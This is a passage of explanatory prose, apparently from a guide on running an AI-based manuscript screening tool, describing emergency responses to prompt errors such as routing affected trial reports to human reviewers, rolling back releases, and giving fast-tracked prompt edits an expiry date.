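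The safest emergency measure is often to leave the prompt alone and send the affected items to human reviewers. The publisher's tool passes about 200 trial reports a month, so a hard rule that sends all of them to reviewers would give them about 100 to read during the two weeks, which takes around eight hours. If reviewers check the registration dates carefully, this stops most of the harm on the first day, and the rule can't affect any other kind of manuscript. If a recent release caused the error, restoring the previous version is also a good option because the team already knows how it behaves.

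Sometimes neither is possible, for instance when there are far too many affected items for people to read. The team may then have to release an edit after only a few hours of checks. It should still run the regression set, which takes minutes, and have someone other than the edit's author read the flips from the previous day's items. The team should decide in advance who can approve such releases, and limit them to errors whose harm is serious and hard to reverse, so that ordinary delays aren't treated as emergencies.

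An emergency edit also needs an expiry date, perhaps two weeks after release. It goes through the ordinary sequence while it is live, and the software removes it if it hasn't passed by that date. Without an expiry date, the edit could stay in the prompt for years, because nobody has a pressing reason to test it once the original problem has gone away.
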